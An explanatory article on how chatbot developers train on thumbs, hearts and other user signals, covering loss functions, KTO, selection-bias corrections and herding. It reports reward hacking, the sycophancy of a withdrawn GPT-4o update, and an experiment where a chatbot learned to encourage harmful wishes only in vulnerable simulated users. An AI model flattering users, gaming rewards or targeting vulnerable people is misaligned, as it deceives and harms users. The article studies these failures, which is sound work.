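# Training AI models on user ratings: what goes wrong and how to combine the feedback

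## What happens to a thumbs-up after a user gives it

Most chatbots show buttons under each answer that users can press to say whether they liked it. A *user rating* is any such reaction from the public in a live product, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. Companies use these ratings to find faults. Some also train on them, which means changing the chatbot so that it produces more answers like the ones people rated well.

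Developers use user ratings late in a chatbot's training. They first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The human opinions behind those scores have traditionally come from paid annotators following written guidelines, and user ratings are another source with different faults.

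### Who trains on user ratings, and why

In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Meta put a research chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website. Users could rate each message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could pick a reason from a short menu (off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam, other). Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that data from paid crowdworkers would not scale and might not reflect what real users care about. A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* how they trained a successor on data collected on the website.

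Companies later used ratings to train commercial products. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the updated model flattered people. Meta has published the most detail. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of the Meta AI assistant partly on heart reactions, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes using thumbs-ups in building the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

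For other companies, the evidence is mostly in their privacy documents, which show that rating one answer can let a company use more than that answer. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on an entire conversation if the user rates an answer in it, even if that user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows the company to store the whole conversation for up to five years after a thumbs rating, unlinked from the user's ID, and to train on it. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when people who have switched off activity saving send feedback, Google collects it along with up to 24 hours of their recent chats and may use both to improve its machine-learning technologies. These documents establish that the companies may train on ratings, but not whether a particular model's reward included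 them or how heavily they counted.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons to train on user ratings: they cost the company nothing, satisfied users are good for business, and ratings could help a chatbot adapt to each person. Ratings also stay current and cover the questions people actually ask, whereas an annotation project covers what its designers thought to include.

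### From the button to a logged example

Suppose a user asks whether to repot an orchid in winter, reads the answer and presses thumbs-up. The company can then store the conversation before the answer (x), the answer (y) and the label (s, which is 1 for a thumbs-up) together. In Han and colleagues' data, x held up to ten earlier turns plus the latest question. Nie and colleagues also included in x the hidden instructions that set up the chatbot's character.

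The developer has to decide which answers to label 0. With thumbs, they can label the thumbs-downs 0 and drop every unrated answer, but that discards nearly all the traffic. Han and colleagues had thumbs data but chose to predict hearts. A heart has no negative counterpart, so they gave a 0 to every answer without a heart. An excellent answer therefore counts against the model if its reader didn't react to it.

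Hearts also appeared on only about 0.1% of messages, so the team built a training set of a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% to give the model enough to learn from. Because of that higher share, the model's raw predictions are too high. They are useful for comparing answers but unreliable as estimates of how often users give hearts.

A thumbs-up is attached to one answer, but the user may have been reacting to something three turns earlier, or to finally finishing the task. No amount of data entirely removes this problem.

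### Predicting the rating

Labels can change a chatbot in two main ways. The first uses a *reward model*, a separate model trained to predict how an answer would be rated. A reward model trained on what users did in the product is a *user-signal model*. Han and colleagues made theirs from a small Llama 3 language model by replacing the part that outputs words with one that outputs a single number.

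That number, u(x, y), can be anything from very negative to very positive. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes it into a probability p between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the model to make the following loss, known as binary cross-entropy, as small as possible on average:

loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each example. If the user pressed the button (s = 1) and the model had predicted a 90% chance of a press, the loss is about 0.1. If the model had predicted 10%, the loss is about 2.3. The loss is largest for confident mistakes, so over many examples the predictions move towards the rates at which people press the button for each kind of answer.

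Paid annotators usually supply something different. They see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and the standard way of turning such choices into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It assigns each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of winning. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. The training loss is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which shrinks as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. Since only the gap matters, adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, and scores on different prompts can't be compared. Nie and colleagues encountered this problem when their preference model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations, for reasons unrelated to quality.

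Pairs have an advantage because both answers follow the same conversation, so whatever made the annotator prefer one must lie in the answers. A user's thumbs-up comes with no such comparison. To measure the effect of losing it, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired choices, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A model trained on these single answers with the cross-entropy loss was about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the intact pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew.

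So the missing pairs are probably a minor problem at the scale of a large product. But the labels in that test still came from annotators who had compared both answers, so the test doesn't show how much worse the results would be if the labels came from the public instead.

### From scores to a different chatbot

The chatbot in training is called the *policy*, because for any conversation x it gives every possible answer y a probability, π(y|x). Reinforcement learning makes answers that the reward model scores highly more probable. The reward model is only an approximation, so with enough unchecked training the policy will learn to give answers that score well for bad reasons and can even be ungrammatical. Raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve its purpose is called *reward hacking*.

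The usual brake is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the model that training started from. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the standard objective, in which π₀ is the starting model and training seeks the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each answer the new policy writes, the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under π₀ shows how much more likely it has become. The divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios, and β sets how heavily training penalizes it.

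The ideal policy for this problem multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose two answers began equally likely and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. A low β therefore makes the policy almost certain to choose an answer with only a slight lead in predicted thumbs-ups. A high β holds back good changes as well as bad ones, because the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, regardless of whether the move was an improvement.

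Developers can also use the predicted rating to choose training examples. Nie and colleagues concluded that their user-signal models were too vulnerable to reward hacking to serve as a direct reward. Instead, they had the chatbot write several candidate answers to real prompts, ranked the answers using the predicted thumbs-up as one of the scores, and fine-tuned the chatbot on the highest-ranked ones. The main reward for reinforcement learning came from annotators.

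### Training on the labels directly

The second route doesn't use a reward model. Its best-known method for thumbs data is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues designed for labels on individual responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the popular alternative, also skips the reward model but needs pairs of responses in which one is preferred.

KTO starts from a measure of how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a rated answer:

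r = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

It compares r with a reference point z₀, which is the policy's overall drift from the starting model (the KL divergence again). Each example then has a value:

- for a liked answer, v = λ × σ(β(r − z₀))
- for a disliked answer, v = λ × σ(β(z₀ − r))

The loss is the average of λ − v. It falls when a liked answer becomes more likely, or a disliked one less likely, relative to the policy's general drift, z₀. If the policy changes so crudely that z₀ rises as fast as r, the loss doesn't fall. β sets how soon the curve flattens out, and λ is a weight that can differ between likes and dislikes to correct for lopsided data. With ten dislikes for every like, the recommended setting counts each like 10 to 15 times as heavily as each dislike.

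KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Chatbot users may not behave that way, but the case for KTO rests more on its results. Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a dataset with only one answer kept per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The model's answers beat a set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with DPO on all the pairs. The error margins overlap, so it is safer to say the methods performed equally well, which is still a good result for KTO with so much less data. KTO is still in use, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

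The S-shaped curve is nearly flat where r is already far above or below z₀, so those examples have almost no effect on training. This matters for ratings from the public, because a thumbs-up on an answer to which the policy now assigns very low probability may well be a slip or a prank, and KTO gives it little weight. But KTO would give equally little weight to a correct rating that is hard for the model to fit. The published tests converted curated comparison data into likes and dislikes, so they are weak evidence of how KTO handles noisy ratings from real users.

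### How public users differ from paid annotators

Users decide for themselves what a thumbs-up means, while annotators follow instructions. Nie and colleagues had annotators answer set questions about each response (whether it was a needless refusal, whether it was a stock phrase), rank alternatives by how engaging they were, and rewrite poor responses.

Users and crowdworkers agree only in part about which messages are good. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge BlenderBot 3 messages, three to a message, and compared their judgments with users' ratings. The crowdworkers approved of 90% of the messages users had liked, but also of 82% of the unrated ones, so a like added little information. Dislikes were more informative. The crowdworkers approved of only 38% of the messages users had marked off topic, though they approved of 53% of those marked nonsensical. Some of those users were careless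 or hostile, and others may have known better than the crowdworkers what they had been asking for. Such disagreement is one reason to keep in mind the *popularity-quality gap*, the difference between how well people rate an answer and how good it is by a standard independent of the rating.

Users also rarely rate messages, whereas an annotator rates everything in the queue. About 31% of BlenderBot 3's users ever gave feedback, and they liked roughly 2% of its messages.

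Users also have a stake in the answer. This makes their ratings informative, because they know better than anyone else whether the advice fitted their problem, but it also leads them to mark down what they didn't want to hear. Han and colleagues found that their heart-predicting model sometimes gave low scores to entirely proper refusals, because users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just turned them down. Training a chatbot on such scores pushes it towards *sycophancy*, which is telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

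An employer knows who its annotators are and can keep them apart, but a company collecting ratings from the public doesn't know who the raters are and can't keep them apart. If a product displays earlier ratings, raters may move towards them, which is called *herding*. Anyone who can open accounts can also attempt *brigading*, in which people or accounts coordinate their ratings to change a result.

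The last difference is that annotators often score somebody else's conversation, while users score their own, which may contain plenty of clues about what they will reward. Williams and colleagues tested where this can lead by repeatedly collecting thumbs from users played by a language model and training the chatbot on them with KTO. In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist, and some of the simulated users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on it. These users gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful wishes, such as a return to drugs. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage those wishes, while giving everyone else sound advice. The researchers had written the clues into the backgrounds, which probably made the vulnerable users easier to spot than real ones would be. The experiment shows that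 ordinary training on thumbs can produce such targeting without anyone intending it, and that an average over all users could easily hide it.

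## Choosing which user signal to learn from, and correcting for who rates

Besides rating a chatbot's answers with a thumbs up or down, users write back, copy the answer, complain, or return the following week. A developer can log all of these reactions and train a user-signal model to predict any of them. Each one rewards something slightly different from a good answer, so the choice of signal affects how the chatbot learns to behave.

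| Signal | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Clear meaning, with both likes and dislikes | Few people press them, and unhappy people may press more |
| Heart | Clear meaning | Favours warmth and farewells; has no negative counterpart |
| Another message within minutes | Plentiful | People also write back to complain |
| Returning the next week | Close to what the company wants | Nobody can tell which answer brought the user back |
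| Copying the answer | Takes users no extra effort | People copy facts and code but rarely small talk |
| Content of the next message | Often explains what went wrong | Another model has to interpret it |
| Written complaint | Names the fault | Rare, and may reflect one person's taste |

### How Meta chose its signals

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as good or bad, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they tested whether people's reactions on their first day with the Meta AI assistant predicted whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. They used a logistic regression that controlled for how heavily each person used the assistant on the first day. When a user's share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of still being active were 1.08 times as high. The figure was 1.05 for thumbs-ups and 0.93 for thumbs-downs.

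Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving. If 30% of users would otherwise stay, the odds are 0.43, and multiplying them by 1.08 raises the share who stay to 31.6%. The same calculation gives 31.0% for thumbs-ups and 28.5% for thumbs-downs. These differences are small and only correlational. Someone who already enjoys talking to an AI may both give hearts and come back, so the regression can't show that changing a chatbot to earn more hearts would keep more users.

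The team chose hearts, partly because users tended to give them to encouraging answers. Hearts are rare, but a product as large as Meta's still collects plenty. The resulting model predicted hearts well: in about 85% of comparisons from conversations it hadn't trained on, it scored an answer with a heart above one without. Yet it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so predicting a signal accurately doesn't show that the signal is worth predicting. The team concluded that the model would probably help only with tone and style.

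Retention is closer to what the company cares about, but it is available only after more than a week and is measured per user rather than per answer. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model.

Nie and colleagues tried five signals for Meta's AI characters: hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. They kept thumbs-ups and continued conversation, which had performed most consistently. In a small study, models predicting these two signals ranked versions of the chatbot in largely the same order as the preference model trained on annotators' judgments.

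Continued conversation is a suitable signal for a product built for chatting, but it would be a risky one for a general assistant. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Training on continuation would have treated the negative messages as signs of success.

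### Four biases in models that predict thumbs

Nie and colleagues found four ways in which their thumbs models went wrong.

The first is delayed feedback. Suppose someone asks for a running plan, and the chatbot sensibly asks about old injuries before writing one. Users tend to rate the finished plan but not the question, so a model trained on these ratings learns to prefer a long, immediate answer to a clarifying question. Han and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained versions of Meta AI on heart reactions. Those versions ended about half as many answers with a follow-up question.

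Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and good wishes. Training then rewards the pleasantries, which Nie and colleagues connect to the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT. The heart data had the same problem, with messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to receive a heart.

The third bias comes from differences between uses. Romantic role-play, for example, had a very different balance of positive and negative ratings from image generation. If 90% of ratings are positive in one and 60% in the other, a model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without learning what makes a good answer in either.

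Finally, the models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. If a user has been cheerful for ten messages, the next answer will probably get a good rating whatever its quality.

Comparing only answers to the same prompt, as annotators do, would remove much of the last two biases but wouldn't reduce the first two, which come from features of the answer itself, such as asking a question or saying goodbye. Because of these biases and the failure of the chatbot's version 12, Nie and colleagues settled on a limited use, ranking candidate answers for fine-tuning. Even this use needs care, partly because the first two biases can still affect the ranking.

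### Correcting for who rates

All of these problems would remain if everybody rated. In practice hardly anybody does, and those who do are unusual. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, put the share of users who give explicit feedback at 1–3%, and note that these people often hold extreme opinions. (BlenderBot 3's much higher share came from visitors to a research demonstration.)

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 700 of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the company receives 7 thumbs-ups and 15 thumbs-downs. The approval rate among raters is 32%, even though 70% of all users are satisfied.

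*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by counting each rating as 1 divided by the probability that such a person would rate. Each thumbs-up then stands for 1/0.01 = 100 people, and each thumbs-down for 1/0.05 = 20:

- satisfied: 7 × 100 = 700
- dissatisfied: 15 × 20 = 300

The estimate is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. It is fragile because each thumbs-up carries so much weight. With five thumbs-ups instead of seven, which could easily happen by chance, it would fall to 62.5%.

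The larger difficulty is finding the 1% and the 5%. The company knows that it had 1,000 users and received 7 thumbs-ups and 15 thumbs-downs, and very different situations produce exactly those numbers:

| Satisfied users | Satisfied who rate | Dissatisfied who rate | Thumbs-ups | Thumbs-downs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7 | 15 |
| 700 | 1% | 5% | 7 | 15 |
| 900 | 0.8% | 15% | 7 | 15 |

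There are three unknowns and only two counts, so more thumbs of the same kind won't help. With a million users the counts would be more precise, but the same range of explanations would still fit them. A formula shows what is missing:

odds of approval among raters = odds of satisfaction among all users × (rating rate of the satisfied ÷ rating rate of the dissatisfied)

In the example, the odds among all users are 700/300 = 2.33. Multiplying by the ratio of rating rates, 1/5, gives odds of 0.47 among raters, or 32%. To estimate the odds among all users from the odds among raters, the company needs that ratio, which must come from data other than the thumbs ratings.

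*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested how much it matters who rates. The study took a public dataset of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4, treated the scores as the truth, and simulated sparse thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chance that a user rated an answer depended on the topic and on whether the user was satisfied. The raw approval rate missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that grouped conversations by topic, with only vague assumptions about how often users rate, still missed by 22 to 33 points. With rough prior knowledge of those rates, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

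If people rate some topics more often than others, the company can correct for this by grouping ratings by topic and weighting each topic by its share of real traffic. This doesn't correct for unhappy users rating more often than happy ones within a topic.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can estimate the missing rating rates from the feedback itself, by noting how often thumbs-ups arrive and how heavily thumbs-downs outnumber them. But those counts depend on both how satisfied users are and how willing they are to rate. In the example, thumbs-downs outnumber thumbs-ups by 15 to 7, while dissatisfied users are actually 5 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. If a company put 15/7 into the formula instead of 5, it would get an estimate of 50%. Using the observed ratio always gives 50%, whatever the counts are. So the method gives good results only if the company already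 has a reasonable idea of the rates.

They also cite a deployed system with a raw approval rate of 34% and a corrected rate of 83%. That gap would arise if dissatisfied users were nine to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. However, the 83% depends on the correction's assumptions, so it is better evidence of how much those assumptions matter than of how good the system was.

### What solicited ratings add

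A *solicited rating* is one given by a user whom the system chose and asked. If the company picks 1,000 users at random and they all reply, about 700 will say they are satisfied, with a margin of error of about three points. The company can compare this result with the volunteered thumbs to estimate how often each group volunteers a rating. Seven thumbs-ups from roughly 700 satisfied users is a rate of 1%, and 15 thumbs-downs from roughly 300 dissatisfied users is a rate of 5%. The company can then use those rates to correct the much larger set of volunteered thumbs, but it has to ask again when users' habits change.

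Some of the people it asks will ignore the question, so asking narrows the difference in response rates but doesn't remove it. If 40% of satisfied users and 50% of dissatisfied users reply, the estimate would be 65%, which is still wrong but far closer than 32%.

Asking users for ratings interrupts them, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied. A company would therefore do better to ask a small random sample of users than to ask everyone. Random selection also makes it harder for an organised group to volunteer its votes. Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X, solicits ratings partly to guard against such groups.

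### Undoing the oversampling of hearts

The same arithmetic corrects for oversampling by Han and colleagues, who raised the share of hearts in their training data from 0.1% to 10%. In real traffic, the odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999, or about 1 to 1,000. In the training data they are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, so the oversampling multiplied the odds by about 111.

A developer recovers a realistic prediction by dividing the predicted odds by 111, which is the same as subtracting log 111 (about 4.7) from the model's raw score u. A predicted 10% becomes 0.1%, and a predicted 50% becomes 0.9%. The developer has to correct each prediction before averaging, because correcting the average gives a different result.

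The correction doesn't change the order of any two answers, so it matters mainly when a developer sets a cut-off or adds the predicted probability of a heart to that of a thumbs-up, which may have been oversampled by a different amount. Han and colleagues' model gave their baseline chatbot an average score of about 2.2%, roughly twenty times the rate at which users actually gave hearts.

The factor of 111 is easy to remove because the developers chose it. The rates at which users react are harder to correct for, since nobody set them and they vary with the kind of answer.

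### When silence isn't a dislike

Silence from satisfied users distorts training mainly when their tendency to react depends on the answer. If they were equally likely to give a heart to any answer they liked, a model trained to predict hearts would still rank the better-liked answers higher. But suppose 80% of readers like a factual answer and only 1 in 2,000 of those gives it a heart, while 60% like a warm farewell and 1 in 200 of those gives it a heart. The factual answer gets hearts from 0.04% of readers and the farewell from 0.3%, so a model that predicted hearts perfectly would score the farewell more than seven times as high, even though fewer people liked it.

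Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this problem for signals such as copying in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They assume that users copy an answer only when they liked it and were also inclined to act. An uncopied answer then belongs to one of three hidden groups: the user liked it but wasn't inclined to act, disliked it but would have copied a good one, or disliked it and wouldn't have copied any answer.

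Let a be the chance that the user liked the answer, and t the chance that the user was inclined to act. If there was no copy, the chance that the user liked the answer anyway is

a(1 − t) / (1 − at)

An answer with a = 0.7 has a 70% chance of being one the user liked, before we know whether they copied it. If they don't copy it, that chance falls to 19% when people usually copy good answers of this kind (t = 0.9), but only to 68% when they seldom do (t = 0.1). Training uses these probabilities instead of 0 for uncopied answers, and alternates between recalculating them and updating the two models that predict a and t.

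Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased: on average, it equals the loss a developer would get by knowing what every user thought. The proof assumes that the estimated chances of belonging to each group are correct. Those chances are hard to estimate because a developer can learn only the product a × t from a log of copies. If 70% of people like an answer and 10% of those copy it, the log looks the same as if 10% like it and 70% of those copy it. Thumbs ratings have the same problem, and a better loss function can't solve it without outside information or assumptions about how the two chances vary.

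In their experiments, the method still worked much better than counting every uncopied answer as a dislike. On three datasets, its predictions explained more of the variation in the true labels, with the share rising from 12% to 31%, from 15% to 52% and from 55% to 79%. The advantage was largest when few satisfied users acted, as is normal in a live product. However, the researchers simulated the copies from existing labels, making the chance of a copy depend on the true label, so it is unclear how well the method would separate taste from habit in a real log. The method also treats every copy as approval, although people sometimes copy an answer to show how bad it is.

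Another way to learn from users who don't leave ratings is to record something nearly everyone does. Chang and colleagues tracked the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they questioned chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. Reward models given only the text picked the worker's preferred answer about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model using the tracking data reached 64%. Mouse movements were more useful than gaze, partly because people have to scroll through long answers. But 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, and the workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. Ordinary users skim, and many are on phones without a mouse.

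### Learning from what users write next

Users send follow-up messages far more often than they give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the messages often contain reasons. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives a discouraging account of training on them. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Praise was rare, and some of it came from people encouraging a chatbot that had agreed to do something harmful. Prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than average.

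They then trained two small models with KTO on the praised and criticised answers. The results were mixed, and one model got worse on WildBench, a set of difficult questions from real users. To use the content of the complaints, they also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and trained the small models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, rewrites made with the complaint in view led to better scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but worse scores on WildBench, where one model scored 23.4 instead of 28.0 and the other 31.8 instead of 51.7.

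Results were better a year later, and some of the noise turned out to come from how researchers process the messages. The classifier that Liu and colleagues used to sort messages into praise, complaint and neither agreed with their hand labels only 55% of the time on fully labelled conversations. Peng and colleagues used a larger model, told it to choose the neutral category unless the evidence was strong, and then dropped most of the neutral messages. That left about 186,000 rated answers. A reward model trained on these answers matched or beat several conventional ones on some tests, particularly those where the better answer was more factual but less polished, though it trailed them on RewardBench, a widely used general test. When Peng and colleagues used their reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, the chatbot's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared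 with 60.4 when it was trained with a reward model built from conventional preference data.

In this work, a small number of wrong labels had a large effect on training. Users often complain when a chatbot properly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find these unjustified complaints, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. This raised the share of test cases in which their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. The headline result doesn't show that the corrections also made the model worse on harmless requests, where its preference for a helpful answer over a refusal fell from 97% to 72%. Han and colleagues had tried to filter their heart data for the same problem with a lightweight classifier and saw only a marginal improvement, so the quality of the check seems to matter a great deal.

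Peng and colleagues also compared two datasets of equal size and found that the one with ten times as many users produced better reward models. A company should therefore be wary of letting a few enthusiastic raters supply most of its labels, even if they are all honest.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, challenge the 2025 finding more directly. They had two models revise answers that real users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism. The larger model dealt with the user's complaint 89% of the time with the criticism and 70% without it, and the smaller model did so 53% and 26% of the time. They then had a strong language model compare the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the criticism had dealt with the complaint. It preferred that revision in just 34% of the larger model's cases and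 54% of the smaller model's. Liu and colleagues also relied on automated judges, so they may have underestimated how much the complaints helped.

This is a good reason to doubt the pessimistic result, but it doesn't overturn it. The experiment measured success by whether a revision addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. On real conversations, human judgments agreed only weakly with that measure. The experiment also tested revision without any training, and a complaint can be very useful for fixing one answer but a poor guide to how the chatbot should answer the next person.

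Don-Yehiya and colleagues' classifier judged that only 47.9% of the criticisms in their data should apply to everyone asking the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but a chatbot trained on that exchange might give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Liu and colleagues similarly suspected from their WildBench results that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions. Filtering out personal requests before training is an obvious remedy, but neither group tested it.

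Complaints can also be useful without anyone interpreting them in detail. *DRIFT* uses the criticised answer as the rejected half of a DPO pair and a new answer from the current model as the preferred half. Two rounds of this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method, which took the preferred half from answers that users had praised, lowered the score to 37.9, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

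Don-Yehiya and colleagues' comparison of vague and detailed complaints may be the most practical result for a company designing its feedback buttons. They planted errors in good answers, then asked a model to revise the answers, giving it different amounts of detail about the errors. Telling the model only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, raised the share of errors fixed by 3 to 10 percentage points. Describing the problem raised it by 6 to 17 points, and explaining how to fix it raised it by 9 to 32. A short text box after a thumbs-down could therefore be much more useful than a thumbs-down alone, at least for feedback from the few people who will fill it in.

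## Keeping earlier ratings from influencing later ones

A single thumbs-up is weak evidence, because the user may have been in a generous mood or pressed the wrong button. Companies average many ratings so that these errors cancel out. This works only if the errors are independent, meaning that one rater's error doesn't help predict another's.

Suppose exactly half of all users would approve of an answer. The average of n independent ratings typically misses 50% by 50/√n percentage points, which is 5 points for 100 ratings and half a point for 10,000. Now suppose there is a slight correlation of 0.05 between any two ratings. The typical error becomes

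50 × √(1/n + 0.05 × (1 − 1/n))

The error is 12 points for 100 ratings and still 11 points for 10,000. More ratings barely help because the part of the error that raters share never averages out. Herding creates this kind of correlation, and it is easy to miss because copied ratings look the same as independent ratings that agree.

### Music downloads and false first votes

A song with many downloads may simply be good, so one website's records can't show how much of the song's success came from people following each other. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running the same market several times. They let 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands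 and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts starting from zero.

A song's share of downloads differed more between these worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. The gap between hits and flops was also wider in all eight worlds than in that group. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of at random. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings partway through. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best tended to regain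 their popularity.

Downloads aren't ratings, but *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) found similar unpredictability when people voted on AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals. It also cites a reanalysis of the music data in which the counts affected which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Another team found no social influence with only ten songs, perhaps because participants had time to try them all. These last two results are mildly reassuring for chatbots, since people have usually read an answer before they rate it.

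In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested how earlier votes affect later ones on a news discussion site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they gave a false up-vote to 4,049 new comments and a false down-vote to 1,942, according to Observatório da Imprensa, and left the rest of about 101,000 comments alone. MIT News reported that the next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it. These comments ended with scores 25% higher on average.

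False down-votes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted more down-votes, but also extra up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting them, and the two reactions cancelled out (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). Taylor and colleagues found little sign that false up-votes had merely drawn more generous people into voting, and concluded that at least some people had changed their opinions. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

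This asymmetry is not general, so an undeserved early compliment does not always do more harm than an undeserved early insult. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) cast random votes on about two-thirds of a sample of 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 Reddit comments. A false up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a false down-vote lowered it by 5%. For comments, a false up-vote made no clear difference to the average score, while a false down-vote cut it by 37%.

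The likely explanation is that Reddit sorts comments by score and by default shows only the top 200, so one early down-vote can hide a comment in a busy thread before anyone can offset the vote. The site in the earlier experiment sorted comments by recency, so its results are better evidence that seeing a score changes opinions. Reddit's results show how much ranking can add to that effect.

### How long a false start lasts

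The main challenge to these findings is that the effects may not last. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that later choices usually undo a worse option's early lead. The option keeps its lead only if each new group chooses it at least as often as earlier people did. If 95% of earlier choices favoured it but only 55% of the next group choose it, its lead shrinks, and the group after that feels less pressure to conform.

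Van de Rijt reanalyzed the 2006 music data, comparing each world's popularity ranking with the ranking by people who saw no counts. Where songs appeared in random order, the average correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.63 in the first half of the downloads to 0.78 in the second. Where songs appeared in order of popularity, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.66.

He then ran a new experiment that went on long enough to show where people's choices would settle. Its 5,068 participants made seven choices between pairs of items such as wallpapers, songs and environmental proposals. Most saw false counts that gave the less-liked item about 93% of earlier choices. The better-liked item eventually won a majority in all seven cases. But when participants could usually see only the options that earlier participants had chosen, the less-liked item kept its lead in two cases.

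Even a lead that eventually disappears can spoil the ratings collected in the meantime. A simple model shows for how long. Each rater copies a randomly chosen earlier rating with probability h, and otherwise judges independently. If a share p of people truly approve and the average so far is A, the next rating is positive with probability

hA + (1 − h)p

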